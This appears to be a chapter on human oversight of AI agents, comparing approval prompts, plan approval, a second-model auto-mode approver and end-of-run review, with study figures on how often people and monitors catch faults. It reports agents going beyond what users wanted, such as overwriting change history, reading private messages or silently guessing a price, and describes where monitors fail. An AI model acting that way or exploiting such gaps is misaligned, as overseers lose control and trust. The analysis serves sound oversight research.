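A single agent could handle the 300 annual reports by starting a fresh session for each one and keeping the table in a file. It would cost about the same as 300 subagents because it would read the same 30 million tokens, and no session would run long enough for much context rot. The agent could also reuse earlier decisions. If it writes in its notes during the session for company 12 that disputes over hiring software count as lawsuits over AI, it can apply that decision to company 45, whereas subagents working at the same time would have to decide separately. A wrong decision in the notes would also carry over to later sessions.

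Checking doesn't require a tree either. A fresh session can reread a report without seeing the first session's reasoning, which is the main benefit of a separate reviewer. The reference program is what helped on atlas, and neither a tree nor a chain has one for deciding what counts as a lawsuit over AI. Newer models also increasingly write well-divided code without subagents. In the long runs, the median single agent wrote one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

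A chain of sessions is slower than a tree. If each report takes ten minutes, one agent needs 50 hours, while 20 subagents working at a time need two and a half hours. The difference is far larger in HCH. The tree that cousin_it proposed contains three million years of work, but it could finish in about ten days if everyone in it asked all ten questions at once.

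## Where humans check the work, from AutoGPT to agent teams (2023–2026)

HCH has human judgement at every node, whereas an agent scaffold usually has one person, at the root, who types the request and reads the reply. Christiano argued in 2023 that people could also step in between an agent's calls. Since then, developers have changed where people can step in several times, partly because people stopped reading what they approved.

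### One command at a time

AutoGPT stopped before every command. The user saw the model's thoughts, its plan and its chosen command, and could approve the command, refuse it or type feedback for the next call. Very little happened without the user seeing it, because starting a subagent was itself a command, and the subagent had no tools and could only send back text. But at four calls per company, the 300 annual reports would need 1,200 approvals, which would take 20 hours at a minute each.

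In continuous mode, AutoGPT did not stop for the user's approval. The developers recommend against this mode in the user guide and warn that the program may run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. Users could cap the number of rounds in advance, but otherwise they could only shut the program down.

Coding agents ask for approval less often because they take some actions without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by default at the time, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system) but could read files without asking. These prompts protect the analyst's computer but don't check the table of lawsuits. When subagent 45 reads a report and returns "none", no prompt appears because nothing on the computer has changed.

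An approval prompt also shows the command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

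### How often people refuse

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

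The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. That explains the decline within a session less easily. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among software practitioners, who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than growing trust.

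Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, and experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

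Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions. That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions may also have less flattering explanations. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the approval prompt, so part of the increase may be the same corrections made by interrupting instead. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. And the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

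### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of this gap probably exists because plans need changes more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for a revision. Still, people evidently read plans, and they seem to want this part of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from a user set off about ten actions.

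Microsoft built a research system around this kind of checkpoint. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, adapted Magentic-One so that its Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team. A run goes as follows:

1. The Orchestrator asks about anything unclear in the request, then writes a list of steps and names an agent for each.
2. The user edits the steps, asks for a new plan or accepts this one. No step runs until the user accepts.
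3. The agents carry out the steps while the user watches, does something else, or takes over the browser.
4. An *action guard* asks for approval of actions that may be hard to undo. Developers mark each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible, and a model judges the middle group.
5. If the plan has to change, the user approves the new one. At the end, the user can inspect the record or ask questions about the answer.

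Mozannar and colleagues tested the design on 162 GAIA tasks, with a language model playing the user. This simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each task and instructions not to reveal the answer. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and Magentic-UI requested help in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, where Magentic-UI had produced none, so better plans can account for only part of the gain. When a stronger model played the user without solution plans, the system completed 42.6% of tasks.

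Twelve real people with some experience of agents also tried it. Seven of them edited plans to add their own preferences, and one called planning together the best part of the system from a safety perspective. In one task they had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

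A plan to look up the prices and compare them is sensible, and nobody reading it could know that the agent would guess one of the prices. Plan approval works best for mistakes that are visible before the work starts, such as the missing definition of "a lawsuit over AI". If the analyst spots it in the plan, one added sentence can correct all 300 briefs, whereas fixing it after the subagents finish may mean rechecking all 300 reports. If the analyst doesn't spot it, each subagent will choose its own definition without the analyst seeing.

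### A second model as the approver

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans run in *auto mode*, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, in which file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, such as shell commands and starting a subagent, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. It first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking, then examines anything it flagged at more length. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides.

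Subagents need extra checks because each one receives the main agent's brief in place of the user's message, so everything in the brief looks as if the user had authorised it. The second model therefore examines each brief before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the brief with what the user wrote, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the second model reviews its actions and can attach a warning to the report. The user normally doesn't see either check.

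In Anthropic's first evaluation, this arrangement wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history. A human assistant could make the same mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

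Auto mode compares better with what people do in practice. In testing, 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous commands, while a later version of auto mode blocked 89% of them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The second comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts do not make people behave safely. But he pointed out that 11% of the harmful actions still got through, and asked for more independent evidence.

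Auto mode brings agents closer to HCH in one respect, because a stand-in for human judgement now operates at many nodes. But the second model checks whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the work is correct. If a subagent misreads the report for company 45 and answers "none", auto mode would let the answer through because the subagent has done nothing dangerous. A careful person at a permission prompt would have let it through too.

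### Reviewing the finished result

When agents run for hours, people do most of the checking at the end. In its autonomous mode, the coding agent Kiro works in an isolated copy of the project and then submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the program. Kiro includes a description of its approach and any trade-offs. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. An engineer at another company still checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, where a mistake could do damage before anyone reviewed the result.

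A reviewer can reject the finished work, ask for changes or edit it, but must first find the mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 participants six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and in two of the tasks it contained a defect that the visible checks did not detect. The instructions explained that those checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

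Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so making people spend longer might not help as much as the figures suggest.

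A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The record of an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

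The researchers then added such a list to Magentic-UI's full record and tested the combination on 12 new participants. Their averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. People found errors somewhat faster with the new display, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The green check marks beside each requirement may have contributed, because they showed the agent's own assessment of what it had done. A summary of a call tree adds another handoff, which can pass the agent's mistakes on to the person checking its work.

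### One person and a thousand pull requests

Review also has to keep up with the agents' output. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes running a Mac app company with no other employees. Each product or area of work has an orchestrator. The agents under it are each responsible for one outcome, such as fixing a bug, and a fresh agent reviews their changes. A top-level orchestrator oversees all of these, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a daily digest of what needs a decision.

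Over two weeks, the company's projects received 5,001 commits, which are saved changes to the code. One app merged 662 pull requests in five days. Reviewing each for 10.8 minutes, the average for a successful review in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, would have taken one person 119 of the 120 hours in those five days. Groth concludes that the human is now the bottleneck. The agents no longer need a person to carry messages between them, as they did when Groth copied bug reports from one conversation to another, but they still wait for a person to make decisions about taste, direction and money.

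A digest makes this manageable by leaving things out. Groth sees only what the top orchestrator selects, which may have passed through two other agents first. In HCH, the copy at the top also sees only a few answers, but human judgement has shaped each of them. Groth's commit counts measure the system's speed, but the account doesn't include how many faults reached users, so the quality of the oversight can't be judged from it.

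### 121 checks, three or two

The choice of checkpoints affects how much time people spend reviewing. Suppose each check takes one minute in the tree of 121 calls, where each call splits its problem into three. Approving every call takes 121 minutes, approving the result of each first-level subtask takes three, and approving only the plan and the final result takes two.

Fewer checks save time, but each one covers more work. A first-level result depends on 40 calls and the final result on all 121. If each call is right 99% of the time, as before, the final answer has a 30% chance of being right with no checks. The table gives that chance for each option, assuming a reviewer notices some share of the faulty pieces, never rejects a good one, and has the program redo each rejected piece once.

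| What the person approves | Time | Reviewer notices 90% of faults | Notices 50% | Notices 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 121 minutes | 88% | 54% | 35% |
| Each first-level subtask | 3 minutes | 65% | 47% | 34% |
| The plan and the result | 2 minutes | 49% | 40% | 33% |

A reviewer's alertness depends on the number of checks. If it didn't, more checks would be better, because catching a fault early means redoing one call instead of the whole tree. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command at roughly the rate in the 14% column, where two hours of approvals raise the chance of success only from 30% to 35%. With two checks, a reviewer who notices half of the faulty results reaches 40%. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study noticed about half of the wrong answers, although they took nearly four minutes for each. Refusing a dangerous command and noticing a wrong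 answer are different skills, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The calculation also assumes that someone can redo faulty work. A review at the end comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database or emailing a customer. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible, which would be about one in a run of 121. Asking a person to approve that one action, as Magentic-UI's action guard does, takes little time.

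### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, arguing that human review of agent-written code gives no real assurance and that other agents should do the reviewing instead. The low detection rates lend this some support. But agents that share a model also miss the same kinds of errors, and a reviewing agent has no more information about what the analyst meant by "a lawsuit over AI" than the agent it reviews.

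The more moderate proposal, to have fewer but better checkpoints, relies on people using the time they save to read more carefully. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

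| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who received only the ten prompts that the model referred to them spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who approved everything, yet they blocked no more. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions, so the people themselves approved the ones that went ahead. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some may have felt protected by their rules, though Yan did not test this explanation. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited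 extra people for the rules group alone.

Even so, all three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were at most 18 of them. This result is consistent with the argument for fewer and clearer prompts, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle it. Fatigue may matter far more over several hundred prompts than over 18.

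In another kind of checkpoint, the agent stops to ask the person a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The person can see from such a question where to look, which they can't from an approval prompt for a routine command. This kind of checkpoint depends on the agent recognising when it should ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

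For the annual reports, the most useful question to ask the analyst would be whether a dispute over hiring software counts as a lawsuit over AI. The analyst could answer it in a few seconds. But the question is most likely to come up when a subagent reads the report for company 45, and an ordinary Claude Code subagent has no tool for asking the user. It would have to include the question in its reply, and the lead agent would have to pass it on.
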